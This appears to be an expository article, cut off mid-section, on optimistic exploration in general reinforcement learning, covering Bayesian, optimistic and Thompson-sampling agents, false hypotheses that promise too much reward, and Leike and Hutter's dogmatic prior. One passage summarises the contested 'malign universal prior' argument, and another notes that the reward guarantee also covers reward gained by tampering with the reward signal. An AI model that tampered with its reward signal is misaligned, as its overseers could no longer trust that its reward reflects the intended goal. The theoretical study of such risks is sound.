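# Optimistic exploration in general reinforcement learning, and how far hypotheses that promise too much reward can exploit it

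## How an agent chooses among rival models of its world

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn by trial and error. An agent, usually a computer program, acts, observes what happens, and receives a number called the reward, which scores how well it is doing. Its task is to collect as much reward as it can in an unfamiliar environment.

In optimistic exploration, one way to choose among rival models, the agent keeps a list of candidate models of its environment and acts on whichever plausible one predicts the most reward. It collects that reward if the model is right, and if the model is wrong, it usually finds out by acting on it and removes it from the list. For some kinds of environment, there are proofs that this eventually leads to near-optimal behaviour. However, a false model determines the agent's next action if it predicts enough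 reward and nothing in the agent's experience contradicts it yet. How likely this is, how long it lasts and how much it hurts performance depend on the details of the agent, as does the comparison with an agent that picks its model at random.

### The setting

At each step $t$, the agent chooses an action $a_t$ from a finite set, and the environment then returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy assigns a probability to each possible next action given the history. An environment assigns a probability to each possible next observation and reward given the history and the agent's latest action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike's doctoral thesis (2016), gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets, whose observations come from cameras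 and other sensors, and whose reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

Most textbook theory assumes a Markov decision process, in which the latest observation contains everything relevant to what comes next. It often also assumes that the agent can get from any situation to any other. General reinforcement learning drops both assumptions. The environment may respond to something the agent did ten thousand steps ago, the agent may see only part of the environment, and nobody resets it after a mistake. The environment may also contain traps, which are situations from which no later action can recover the lost reward.

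We still assume that the true environment, written $\mu$, belongs to a countable class $\mathcal{M}$ of environments that the agent can consider. Each member of that class is a hypothesis. Leike regards this as a weak assumption as long as the class is large, such as the class of all computable environments. However, a class large enough to be sure of containing the true environment also contains many false hypotheses, some of which predict very high reward.

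Rewards that come sooner count for more. Under geometric discounting with a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, a reward $k$ steps ahead carries the weight $\gamma^k$. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, from a history $h$ on, is then

$$V_\nu^\pi(h) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^{k}\,\mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\big[r_{t+k}\,\big|\,h\big],$$

where $t$ is the step that follows $h$ and $\mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi$ is the expectation when $\pi$ acts in $\nu$. The factor $1-\gamma$ keeps values between 0 and 1, so that a policy which earns 0.5 at every step has the value 0.5. $V_\nu^*(h)$ stands for the value of the best policy in $\nu$, and $\pi_\nu^*$ for such a policy. The main source on optimistic agents, Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, leaves the factor out, and values there run up to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

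Discounting also fixes how far ahead the agent needs to look. The rewards that lie $k$ or more steps ahead hold the share $\gamma^k$ of the total weight. The effective horizon $H(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest $k$ that brings this share down to $\varepsilon$:

$$H(\varepsilon) = \left\lceil \frac{\log \varepsilon}{\log \gamma} \right\rceil .$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the horizon is 29 steps, since $0.9^{28} \approx 0.052$ and $0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 299. If the reward at step $t$ instead has weight $t^{-2}$, the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an agent at step $t$ then has to look about $99t$ steps ahead.

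### Three decision rules

A Bayesian agent begins with a prior, a positive weight $w(\nu)$ for every hypothesis, with the weights adding up to 1. The mixture $\xi = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu$ is the environment that results from averaging all hypotheses by weight. After a history $h$ the agent updates each weight to its posterior probability,

$$w(\nu \mid h) = w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(h)}{\xi(h)},$$

so that a hypothesis gains weight when it gave what happened a higher probability than the mixture did. A deterministic hypothesis, one that allows exactly one outcome for each action, drops to zero at its first wrong prediction.

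The Bayes-optimal agent chooses the policy with the highest value on average over all hypotheses:

$$\pi_{\text{Bayes}} \in \arg\max_\pi \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu\mid h)\,V_\nu^\pi(h).$$

The best-known agent of this kind is Marcus Hutter's AIXI. Loosely speaking, its class contains every environment a computer could simulate. Its "universal" prior gives each hypothesis the weight $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. AIXI is a theoretical benchmark that no computer can run.

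The optimistic agent maximises over policies and hypotheses together:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}} \in \arg\max_\pi\, \max_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_h} V_\nu^\pi(h).$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_h$ is the set of hypotheses that the agent still holds plausible after $h$, and in most of the theory this set is finite. The formula doesn't weight the hypotheses, so among those in the set, only the size of each one's "promise" matters, meaning the value that it assigns to its own best policy. Sunehag and Hutter accordingly build each agent from a function that turns the history into a set of hypotheses and a decision function that turns this set into an action. Their optimistic agents all use the decision function above but differ in how they add and remove hypotheses.

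Thompson sampling, which Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing among options with unknown pay-offs, relies on chance. The agent draws one hypothesis $\rho$ with its posterior probability and acts as if $\rho$ were true:

$$\rho \sim w(\cdot\mid h), \qquad \text{follow } \pi_\rho^* \text{ for } H(\varepsilon) \text{ steps, then draw again.}$$

In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016), the agent keeps to the hypothesis it has drawn for a whole effective horizon, and $\varepsilon$ shrinks slowly over the agent's life. In earlier work by Ortega and Braun, the agent drew a new hypothesis at every step. This difference matters a good deal for how long the agent can go on acting on a false hypothesis.

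An inequality puts the rules in order. For any history,

$$\max_\pi V_\xi^\pi(h) \;\le\; \sum_{\nu} w(\nu\mid h)\,V_\nu^*(h) \;\le\; \max_\nu V_\nu^*(h),$$

where the last maximum runs over the hypotheses that still have weight. On the left is the value that the Bayes-optimal agent expects. In the middle is the average promise of a hypothesis that Thompson sampling draws, and it is higher because every hypothesis may now name its own best policy, whereas the Bayesian has to find one policy for all of them. On the right is what an optimist expects if it holds all of these hypotheses plausible.

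### One choice, three agents

An agent has two levers and $\gamma = 0.9$. It knows that the left lever pays 0.5 every time. It has two hypotheses about the right lever. Under "rich" the lever pays 1 every time, and under "plain" it pays 0. The agent gives "rich" a probability of 0.05.

The Bayes-optimal agent needs to compare only two plans. Pulling the left lever forever has value 0.5. Trying the right lever once, and staying with it only if it pays, has value 1 if "rich" is true and $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ if "plain" is true. If the agent gives "rich" probability $p$, the trial has value $0.45 + 0.55p$, which exceeds 0.5 only when $p$ is above $1/11$, or about 0.09. At $p = 0.05$ the agent therefore pulls the left lever. It keeps doing so because the left lever pays the same under both hypotheses, so pulling it never changes the agent's probabilities. In general the threshold is $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$,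 which falls to $1/101$ at $\gamma = 0.99$, so an agent that patient would try the right lever at $p = 0.05$.

The best possible reward is 1 under "rich" and 0.5 under "plain", so the optimist pulls the right lever. It would do the same even if the probability of "rich" were one in a million. A reward of 1 confirms the choice, but a reward of 0 refutes "rich", and the optimist then goes back to the left lever for good.

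Thompson sampling draws "plain" with probability 0.95 and then spends 29 steps on the left lever before drawing again. The odds stay the same at each draw because we hold $\varepsilon$ at 0.05 for simplicity. It eventually draws "rich" and tries the right lever, on average after 19 such stretches, or 551 steps.

If "rich" is true, the Bayes-optimal agent loses half of the attainable reward forever, the optimist loses nothing, and Thompson sampling loses half for a few hundred steps and nothing afterwards. If "plain" is true, the Bayes-optimal agent does best because it never explores.

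### Why exploration needs a rule of its own

The Bayesian in this example correctly predicts what it experiences, since it expects 0.5 at every step and gets 0.5. Leike proves a general result of this kind. If the prior gives the true environment any weight at all, then for every policy $\pi$ the difference $V_\xi^\pi(h) - V_\mu^\pi(h)$ goes to zero with probability 1 as the history grows, provided $\pi$ itself generates the history. The agent therefore learns the value of the policy it follows. The theorem doesn't cover the policies it does not follow, because an agent sees only the results of its own actions, and so a false belief about an untried action can last forever.

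A Bayesian agent does not keep exploring forever, even with a broad prior, according to a result of Laurent Orseau that Leike's thesis restates. Suppose that staying put gives a reward of 0.5 per step, while the alternative is a detour that gives no reward for nearly an entire effective horizon. If the agent took this detour infinitely often, its true value at the start of each late detour would be close to zero, and by the theorem mentioned above, its own estimate would have to approach zero too. But the true environment is deterministic and never loses weight in the agent's beliefs, and staying put gives 0.5 in it, so the agent always estimates that it can achieve a value of at least $w(\mu)/2$. It must therefore stop taking detours at some point. In an environment that looks the same until that point and changes afterwards, it then falls short of the best attainable value by 0.5 at every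 later step.

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) lists several repairs, including agents that seek information for its own sake, a Bayesian agent with added bursts of exploration, Thompson sampling, and optimism. Optimism is distinctive because it explores selectively, testing whether promising options are as good as they might be without finding out how bad the poor ones are. Sunehag and Hutter illustrate this with options whose return is known only to within an interval. An agent that seeks to reduce uncertainty prefers an option with a return in [0, 0.3] to one in [0.7, 0.8] because it knows less about the first, even though the first option's best case is worse than the second's worst case. An optimist would choose the second. But it would prefer an option in [0.2, 0.85] to the one in [0.7, 0.8], because 0.85 is higher than 0.8. A Bayesian with uniform beliefs would compare the midpoints, 0.525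 and 0.75, and choose the option in [0.7, 0.8].

Optimism is irrational by the classical axioms, so Sunehag and Hutter loosen them to allow it. A classical agent accepts one side of a bet exactly when it rejects the other, which implies, with some milder conditions, that a single probability distribution governs all its bets. Under the loosened axioms, an agent that rejects one side must still accept the other, but it may also accept both. Such an agent behaves as if it had a set of probability distributions and took any bet that at least one of them favours. Sunehag and Hutter defend this by arguing that bets come one at a time, and that betting is the only way to learn when only those who bet see the outcome. That defence seems fair as long as each bet is small compared with what comes after, but it gets weaker as the stakes of a single trial grow.

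### What it means to learn to act well

Since no agent can act optimally before it knows its environment, the theory asks for optimal behaviour in the limit. Write $h_t$ for the history after $t$ steps and

$$\Delta_t = V_\mu^*(h_t) - V_\mu^\pi(h_t)$$

for the gap between the best attainable value and the value of the agent's own policy. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, introduced two standards. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class if, whichever member of the class is true, $\Delta_t$ goes to zero (with probability 1, when chance is involved). It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the running average $\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k\le t}\Delta_k$ does. The third version, optimality in mean, requires that the expected gap $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_t]$ go to zero.

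Strong optimality implies both weak optimality and optimality in mean. An agent that makes a serious error at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and otherwise acts perfectly, is weakly but not strongly optimal, at least under geometric discounting. If an agent instead errs at each step $t$ independently with probability $1/t$, it is optimal in mean but practically certain to keep making errors forever. Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is optimal in mean in any countable class of environments, and some optimistic agents are strongly optimal in smaller classes.

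Lattimore and Hutter show that no deterministic policy can meet the strong standard in the class of all deterministic computable environments, given a computable discount function. Their proof starts with an environment that has two actions, "up", which pays 0.5, and "down", which pays nothing. After some time $T$, a strongly optimal policy must never again choose "down" for an unbroken stretch that holds a quarter of the remaining discount weight. A second environment is identical except that, after $T$, such a stretch unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". The policy never performs the stretch, so it never finds the reward, and its value stays at most 0.5 where at least 0.75 is available.

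All three versions compare the agent with the best policy from the history it has already reached, not with the best policy from the beginning. Lattimore and Hutter remark that an agent that enters a hell it cannot escape therefore counts as optimal from then on, because nothing it could still do would be any better. Sunehag and Hutter make the same point about an agent that can destroy itself. A proof of asymptotic optimality thus describes how well an agent learns, and it can hold even for an agent that has ruined its chances of future reward.

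### Overpromising hypotheses and capture

Suppose instead that, of the two environments in Lattimore and Hutter's proof, the one without the hidden reward is the true one. Then the hypothesis with the hidden reward is false, and it promises at least 0.75 where no policy can earn more than 0.5. A false hypothesis $\nu$ is overpromising if some policy earns more under it than any policy earns in the true environment, that is, if $V_\nu^*(h) > V_\mu^*(h)$. This one is also hard to refute, because the agent can only do so by choosing "down" for a long stretch without reward.

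A hypothesis that predicts too much reward can be called deceptive if the word describes only its effect on the agent. The hypothesis is a function from histories and actions to probabilities, and it need not have aims. Its predictions may be too high because of a coding error or because it was fitted to too little data. Usually, though, it is present because the class of hypotheses is large. For every history, the class of all computable environments includes one that fits the history and predicts that pressing some button next will bring a reward of 1 at every step from then on.

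An argument that goes back to the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano does, however, attribute strategic behaviour to some hypotheses in the universal prior, which AIXI uses. That prior gives weight to every computer program, and some short programs simulate entire universes. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) argues that many of these universes will contain beings with preferences, who will have an incentive to influence decisions based on the prior and will be able to do so by altering their own program's output. The argument is contested. The post *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that nobody can compute the universal prior, so beings inside a program cannot strictly speaking use it or simulate anyone who does. Wyeth had held that giving weight to such meddling is simply good reasoning, but *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*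 (2025) gives up part of this scepticism. The concern is greater for an optimistic agent, because once a hypothesis counts as plausible, its weight plays no part in the agent's choice. A false promise of reward can mislead such an agent even if no one designed it to, and the results on optimistic agents do not depend on whether anyone did.

An agent is captured when it follows the policy that a false hypothesis recommends. Capture can be measured by its probability, the number of steps it lasts, and the reward the agent loses. A false prediction of reward does no harm if the recommended policy happens to be the right one. A false hypothesis can also capture an agent by predicting too little reward, as happens to the Bayesian agent at the levers when "rich" is true.

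For the overpromising case, let "plain" be true, so that "rich" is the false hypothesis, with its recommendation "always pull the right lever".

| Agent | Probability of capture | Duration | Value lost, counted from the moment of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 0 | none | 0 |
| Optimist | 1, at the first step | 1 step | 0.05 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.05 at each draw, 1 in the long run | 29 steps | 0.48 |

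The optimist loses $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$ and nothing more. Thompson sampling, as Leike and colleagues define it, does not break off a plan that has already failed, so it pulls a worthless lever for a full horizon and loses $0.5 \times (1 - 0.9^{29}) \approx 0.48$. If it drew a new hypothesis at every step, it too would be captured for only one step. It commits to a plan because some rewards, like the one behind the long stretch of "down", appear only to an agent that follows one plan for a long time.

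Which agent does worse depends on whether reward is discounted. Thompson sampling's expected discounted loss from the start is about 0.025, half the optimist's, because capture is unlikely at first and discounting shrinks later losses. Without discounting, Thompson sampling loses 14.5 in reward and the optimist loses 0.5.

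## An optimist with a finite list of deterministic models

In the lever example, one pull was enough to rule out "rich", because a single wrong prediction refutes a deterministic hypothesis. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, built an optimistic agent for any finite list of deterministic hypotheses that includes the true one. The other hypotheses can describe any deterministic environment, including ones with long memories, hidden conditions and traps.

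### The algorithm

The agent starts with the whole list and then proceeds as follows.

1. Work out the promise $V_\nu^*(h)$ of every hypothesis $\nu$ on the list and pick the hypothesis $\nu^*$ with the highest. In a tie, take the one that comes first on the list.
2. Take the next action of its best policy $\pi^*$ and see what observation and reward come back.
3. Delete every hypothesis that predicted something else, whether or not the agent was following it.
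4. If $\nu^*$ is still on the list, return to step 2. If not, return to step 1.

There is no separate exploration phase, and no probabilities enter at any point. Sunehag and Hutter prove that from some finite time $T$ on, the agent's policy $\pi^\circ$ is as good as any policy could be:

$$V_\mu^{\pi^\circ}(h_t) = V_\mu^*(h_t) \quad\text{for all } t \ge T.$$

The gap $\Delta_t$ becomes exactly zero here, while strong asymptotic optimality only requires it to approach zero. A Bayesian agent's gap may never reach zero, even with a finite list and a positive prior weight on every hypothesis. This happened to the Bayesian agent at the levers when "rich" was true.

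### The proof

Each contradiction removes at least one hypothesis from a finite list, so the contradictions must end. The true hypothesis stays on the list because it never makes a wrong prediction. After some time $T$ the list no longer changes, and the agent follows one hypothesis $\nu^*$ from then on.

This hypothesis may be false. But a wrong prediction would remove it, and nothing leaves the list after $T$, so everything it predicts about the agent's path must come true. The agent then receives exactly the rewards that $\nu^*$ predicts for $\pi^*$. Their value was the highest promise on the list, and since the true environment $\mu$ is also on the list, the highest promise is at least $V_\mu^*$. Written out for any $t \ge T$, with $\mathcal{M}_t$ for the list at step $t$,

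$$V_\mu^{\pi^\circ}(h_t) = V_{\nu^*}^{\pi^*}(h_t) = \max_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_t} V_\nu^*(h_t) \ge V_\mu^*(h_t).$$

No policy can earn more than $V_\mu^*$ in the true environment, so the two ends of the chain are equal.

The second equality needs some care. The agent picked $\nu^*$ at some earlier step, and the proof needs $\nu^*$ to remain the most promising hypothesis at every later one. Suppose that the agent picks it at step $t$ and that at a later step $s$ another surviving hypothesis $\nu'$ promises more. Both hypotheses correctly predicted the rewards in between, so they agree on the discounted sum $C$ of those rewards. Under $\nu'$, a policy that follows $\pi^*$ until $s$ and then switches to the best policy for $\nu'$ was worth

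$$C + \gamma^{s-t}\,V_{\nu'}^*(h_s) \;>\; C + \gamma^{s-t}\,V_{\nu^*}^*(h_s)$$

already at step $t$. The right-hand side is the promise for which the agent chose $\nu^*$. It would therefore have chosen $\nu'$ instead, which contradicts the assumption.

This argument works only if the agent at step $t$ weighs the rewards after step $s$ against each other the same way it will at step $s$. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) call such discounting time-consistent in *Time Consistent Discounting*. They prove that discounting is time-consistent exactly when the weights an agent uses later are a constant multiple of the weights it used at the start. If the weights depend only on the delay, only geometric discounting is time-consistent. Weights fixed by the date, such as the $t^{-2}$ of the previous section, are also time-consistent.

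Lattimore and Hutter also give an example of what happens without it. An agent that counts only the next two rewards can collect 1/2 now, 2/3 after waiting one step, 3/4 after waiting two, and so on. It plans to wait one step and collect 2/3. But after that step, the 3/4 is within its horizon, so it waits again, and it keeps waiting forever and earns nothing. The agent knows its environment perfectly, so no observation ever contradicts its model, but it never gets the reward it expects because it never carries out its plan. An agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ waits two steps and then collects, since $0.9^2 \times 3/4 \approx 0.61$ is the largest discounted reward available.

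### How a false hypothesis can last

If nothing ever refutes the hypothesis the agent is following, the agent receives all the reward that the hypothesis predicts. The agent can therefore follow a false hypothesis indefinitely only if it correctly predicts the rewards and observations on the path the agent takes, even if it is wrong about everything else.

Consider an agent with three levers, where A pays 0.5 every time and B and C pay nothing. Its list contains the truth and two false hypotheses, one that B pays 1 and another that C pays 0.3, each otherwise correct. The optimist pulls B, receives nothing and deletes the first false hypothesis. The truth and the remaining false hypothesis now both promise 0.5 and recommend A. If the false one comes first on the list, the agent follows it forever and loses no reward, but it never finds out that C pays nothing. Sunehag and Hutter also note,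 in the appendix to their 2015 article, that the surviving hypotheses all agree along the chosen path, even though looking left instead of right might have told them apart. The guarantee concerns only the reward signal, so it also covers reward that the agent gets by tampering with that signal.

An overpromising hypothesis cannot last in this way. Let $\delta_t = V_{\nu^*}^*(h_t) - V_\mu^*(h_t)$ be the amount by which the hypothesis overpromises at step $t$. If the agent follows it for one step and it correctly predicts the reward $r$, then

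$$V_{\nu^*}^*(h_t) = (1-\gamma)\,r + \gamma V_{\nu^*}^*(h_{t+1}), \qquad V_\mu^*(h_t) \ge (1-\gamma)\,r + \gamma V_\mu^*(h_{t+1}).$$

The second relation is an inequality because some other action might have been better in the true environment. Subtracting gives $\delta_{t+1} \ge \delta_t/\gamma$, so when $\gamma = 0.9$ the excess grows by at least 11 per cent per step. But all values lie between 0 and 1, so the excess cannot exceed 1. A hypothesis that overestimates the value by $\delta$ can therefore make at most $\log\delta/\log\gamma$ correct predictions in a row while the agent follows it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an excess of 0.5 leads to a wrong prediction by the seventh step, an excess of 0.1 by the 22nd, and an excess of 0.01 by the 44th.

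How long an optimist will wait for a predicted reward depends on the limit on reward. A hypothesis might predict that a lever gives nothing for a while and then gives the maximum reward at every pull. With a discount factor of 0.9, an optimist that can get 0.5 per step elsewhere will accept six unrewarded pulls if the maximum is 1, because $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$ and $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$. It would accept 72 if the maximum were 1,000, and 137 if it were a million. The wait grows slowly with the maximum, but if reward had no limit, a hypothesis could make the agent wait for any length of time by predicting a large enough reward at the end.

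### How many steps go wrong

The theorem gives no bound on $T$, because a false hypothesis may predict correctly for a million steps before it makes an error. Sunehag and Hutter can, however, bound the number of steps at which the agent falls short of the optimum by more than some tolerance $\varepsilon$.

If the next $\ell$ predictions of the current hypothesis are correct, the agent receives everything that the hypothesis promised for those steps. Only later rewards can disappoint it, and they hold the share $\gamma^\ell$ of the total weight. The promise was at least the true optimum, so the agent is within $\gamma^\ell$ of the optimum. It can thus fall short by more than that only during the last $\ell$ steps before a wrong prediction, and the agent can run through at most $|\mathcal{M}|-1$ false hypotheses. The number of bad steps is therefore at most

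$$(|\mathcal{M}|-1)\,\frac{\log(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))}{\log\gamma}.$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ appears because the formula uses Sunehag and Hutter's scale for value. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the maximum value on that scale is 10, so a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is one hundredth of the maximum. The formula gives $\log 0.01/\log 0.9 \approx 43.7$, or 44 whole steps per false hypothesis, which is the effective horizon $H(0.01)$. With ten false hypotheses, the agent has at most 440 bad steps in its lifetime. The theorem in the 2015 article replaces $\log\gamma$ with the simpler $\gamma-1$, which raises the bound to about 46 steps per hypothesis.

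The bound is loose for many lists, because the agent only follows hypotheses that predict at least as much value as the true one. But an agent can come close to it. Suppose a home lever gives a reward of 0.0105 at every pull and ten other levers give nothing. Each of ten false hypotheses names a different one of these ten levers and predicts that it will give a reward of 1 from the 44th consecutive pull on. The predicted rewards are worth $0.9^{43} \approx 0.0108$, slightly more than the home lever. The optimist therefore pulls the first lever 44 times, then the second, and so on. It goes 440 steps without reward, and at 412 of them its value falls short of the optimum by more than a hundredth of the maximum possible value.

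The optimist loses little, though, because the home lever would have yielded a total of only 4.6 over those 440 steps. It waits that long only because the home lever yields so little. If the lever yielded 0.5 per pull, each false hypothesis of this kind could hold the agent for at most seven pulls, and the agent would lose 3.5 in undiscounted reward. At this discount factor, the agent loses less than 3.9 in one unrewarded wait, whatever the home lever yields.

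A Bayes-optimal agent would hardly ever pull these levers. If only one lever were in doubt, the agent would have to be about 97 per cent sure that the lever gives a reward before 44 unrewarded pulls were worth it. The optimist starts pulling however improbable the hypothesis is, because the designer's view of its probability can only affect which hypotheses go on the list and in what order. In a deterministic world, the agent therefore follows an overpromising hypothesis with probability 1 if that hypothesis has the highest promise on the list.

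### Conservative and liberal optimists

Sunehag and Hutter call this agent conservative because it keeps its hypothesis until an outcome contradicts it. A liberal optimist searches again for the most promising hypothesis at every step. By the time-consistency argument, the current hypothesis remains among the most promising until it is contradicted, so a liberal agent can switch before then only to an equally promising hypothesis or another equally good policy.

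Such ties can disappear once the agent acts. Two of the levers above that give no reward have the same promise at first. After one pull of the first lever, the agent is one step closer to that lever's supposed reward but no closer to the other's, so a liberal agent keeps pulling the first.

A worse case would be a tie at every step between collecting a prize now and waiting for a larger one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a prize that grows by a factor of $1/0.9$ with each step of waiting always has the same discounted value, so a liberal agent could keep waiting for as long as the prize kept growing. The limit on reward also rules this out, because a prize of 0.5 can grow this way for only six steps before the next increase would take it above 1.

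The journal article proves that liberal agents also become optimal after finitely many steps. To extend the error bound to them, it turns a liberal agent into a conservative one by adding an environment that, at each step, behaves like the hypothesis the agent is using. The liberal agent then acts as if it followed this one environment throughout. An outcome contradicts the added environment exactly when it contradicts the hypothesis in use, so the construction adds no contradictions and the bound still holds. In noisy environments, only liberal agents are available, because a hypothesis there can stop being the most promising without having been refuted.

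### Environments built from laws

A bound that grows in proportion to the number of hypotheses is poor if the list is long, but in general no agent can do much better. *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) shows this for noisy environments with a class of $N$ hypotheses and $N$ actions, where each hypothesis makes a different action slightly better than the rest, so the agent learns nothing about one action by trying another. Markov decision processes are much easier. The number of hypotheses needed to cover them grows exponentially with the number of states, but the number of errors need grow no faster than the square of the number of states, because one fact about one state rules out a large part of the class.

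Sunehag and Hutter extend this idea to general environments using laws. They describe each observation as a list of features, one of which is the reward. Given the history and an action, a law predicts some of these features and leaves the others blank. A set of laws is complete if, in every situation, each feature is predicted by at least one law, and coherent if no two laws ever make conflicting predictions. A complete and coherent set determines exactly one environment. The hypotheses are all the environments determined by such sets drawn from a given stock of laws.

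Their example is an environment that always shows the same $m$ binary features. Each feature has one law that sets it to 0 and one that sets it to 1, so there are $2m$ laws, which combine into $2^m$ environments. With 20 features, this makes 40 laws and 1,048,576 environments. If the agent sees that the seventh feature is 1, it rules out the law that sets that feature to 0, along with half of the environments.

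When an environment makes a wrong prediction, so does at least one of its laws, so there cannot be more contradictions than laws. The number of contradictions is at most $|\mathcal{T}| - l$, where $|\mathcal{T}|$ is the number of laws and $l$ is the smallest number of laws that makes up a complete environment. For the binary features, this is $2m - m = m$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the tolerance used above, the bound for 20 features falls from about 46 million steps to 880.

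Without coherence, two laws in the same environment could disagree, so the environment might follow a law on some occasions and break it on others. A wrong prediction by the law would then not be enough to rule out the environment, and the agent could not discard the law and the environment together.

Counting laws instead of environments gives a better error bound but doesn't change what the agent does. The algorithm already deletes every hypothesis that makes a wrong prediction, and under coherence these are exactly the environments that contain a refuted law. In the example with the binary features, even the better bound is far too high, because the agent sees all the features at once and one observation rules out every wrong environment. The ten unpaid levers are a more realistic test. Suppose that any combination of them might pay from the 44th pull on. There are then 1,024 environments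 but only 21 laws, two for each doubtful lever and one for the home lever. A complete environment needs 11 laws, so there can be at most ten contradictions. The bound is again 440 steps, and the optimist still makes 412 errors if none of the ten levers pays.

The harm done by false predictions of high reward therefore depends on how many separate tests it takes to refute them, not on how many there are. If they all depend on a few shared laws, refuting those laws refutes them all, but the agent has to test false predictions about unrelated parts of the environment one by one.

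### What the argument depends on

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, consider optimistic algorithms vulnerable to traps and to misspecification, where the reward does not fully match what the designer wants. The theorem protects against neither, since it allows traps in the environment and takes the reward signal as given. The proof also assumes a deterministic environment and a finite list of models that includes the true one.

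If the true environment is not on the list, part of the proof still holds. While the agent follows a hypothesis that survives, it receives the reward that hypothesis predicted. But the highest reward predicted by any hypothesis on the list may now be lower than what the agent could really get. If a lever gives a reward of 1 and every hypothesis predicts 0, the agent settles for 0.5 elsewhere and never sees any evidence against its choice. The rest of the proof also holds without the true environment if some surviving hypothesis always predicts at least as much reward as the agent could really get. Outcomes can also contradict every hypothesis, which empties the list and stops the algorithm.

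The list also has to be finite, since otherwise there might always be another model to test that promises too much reward. Leike remarks that, intuitively, an asymptotically optimal agent must keep exploring for entire effective horizons infinitely often. The optimist with a finite list doesn't have to, because eventually nothing is left that could change its plan. Lattimore and Hutter show that for the class of all deterministic computable environments, no agent can achieve even weak optimality under some discount functions, though it is achievable under geometric discounting.

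Because the models are deterministic, the agent can delete a hypothesis after one wrong prediction. With noise, a reward lower than predicted may just be bad luck, so the agent has to decide how much evidence it needs before rejecting the hypothesis.

The theorem measures errors only from the history the agent has reached, so if a false promise leads it into a trap, nothing it does there counts as an error. The limit of 44 bad steps per false hypothesis therefore holds even if the optimist loses all future reward in the first one. Lattimore and colleagues point out that in some classes of environments the algorithm with the fewest errors would deliberately head for a trap, which they consider a failure of the criterion.

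## Optimistic AIXI, and a false promise added on purpose

The guarantee for the optimist with a finite list holds only if the true environment is on the list. AIXI largely avoids this difficulty because its class contains every environment that a computer could simulate. Hutter conjectured that AIXI would be weakly asymptotically optimal in all of them. Orseau disproved this in 2010 in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, and his result also covers Bayesian agents with any other fixed prior over that class. Lattimore and Hutter explain that his proof relies on the agent stopping exploration early, as described in the first section.

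In *Optimistic AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter (2012) proposed giving the agent several priors and letting it act on whichever promises the most reward. They wanted the agent to explore for longer and its behaviour to depend less on an arbitrary choice of prior.

### A prior that forbids exploration

AIXI's prior depends on the programming language used to measure the length of programs. The choice of language hardly matters for pure prediction, because changing it adds at most a fixed number of errors when a computer program generates the sequence. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that this guarantee does not extend to agents that act, since an unlucky or adversarial choice of language can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy, however bad.

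Let $\pi$ be such a policy, for example one that always pulls the same lever, and let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture. Leike and Hutter define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. Once the agent does anything else, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 forever. They then mix the two, with a small positive number $\varepsilon$:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

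Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior. It is still universal because it gives every computable environment some weight. (They allow the weights to add up to less than 1.) $\nu$ and $\xi$ make the same predictions while the agent follows $\pi$, so nothing the agent sees can shift weight from one to the other. Their posterior shares stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$.

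After a history $h$, continuing with $\pi$ has the value $V_\xi^\pi(h)$ under both. Any other action earns nothing under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. The agent therefore keeps to $\pi$ at every history where

$$V_\xi^\pi(h) > \varepsilon .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent will keep following a policy from which it expects 0.02, even if some other policy would earn 1 at every step. The threat of punishment is false, but the agent never finds out because it never takes the actions that would supposedly be punished.

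The condition is on the value of $\pi$ under $\xi$, which approaches the true value of $\pi$ as experience accumulates. An agent that has followed $\pi$ for long enough will therefore go on following it if $\pi$ keeps earning clearly more than $\varepsilon$. If $\pi$ earns almost nothing, the agent has little to lose and may stop following it. Leike and Hutter also prove that, for any computable policy and any $\varepsilon$, there is a universal prior for which AIXI's value from the start is within $\varepsilon$ of that policy's in every environment.

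They name optimism and an added exploration component as two possible remedies. Leike later proved that Thompson sampling has an optimality guarantee that does not depend on a lucky choice of prior.

### Acting on the most promising prior

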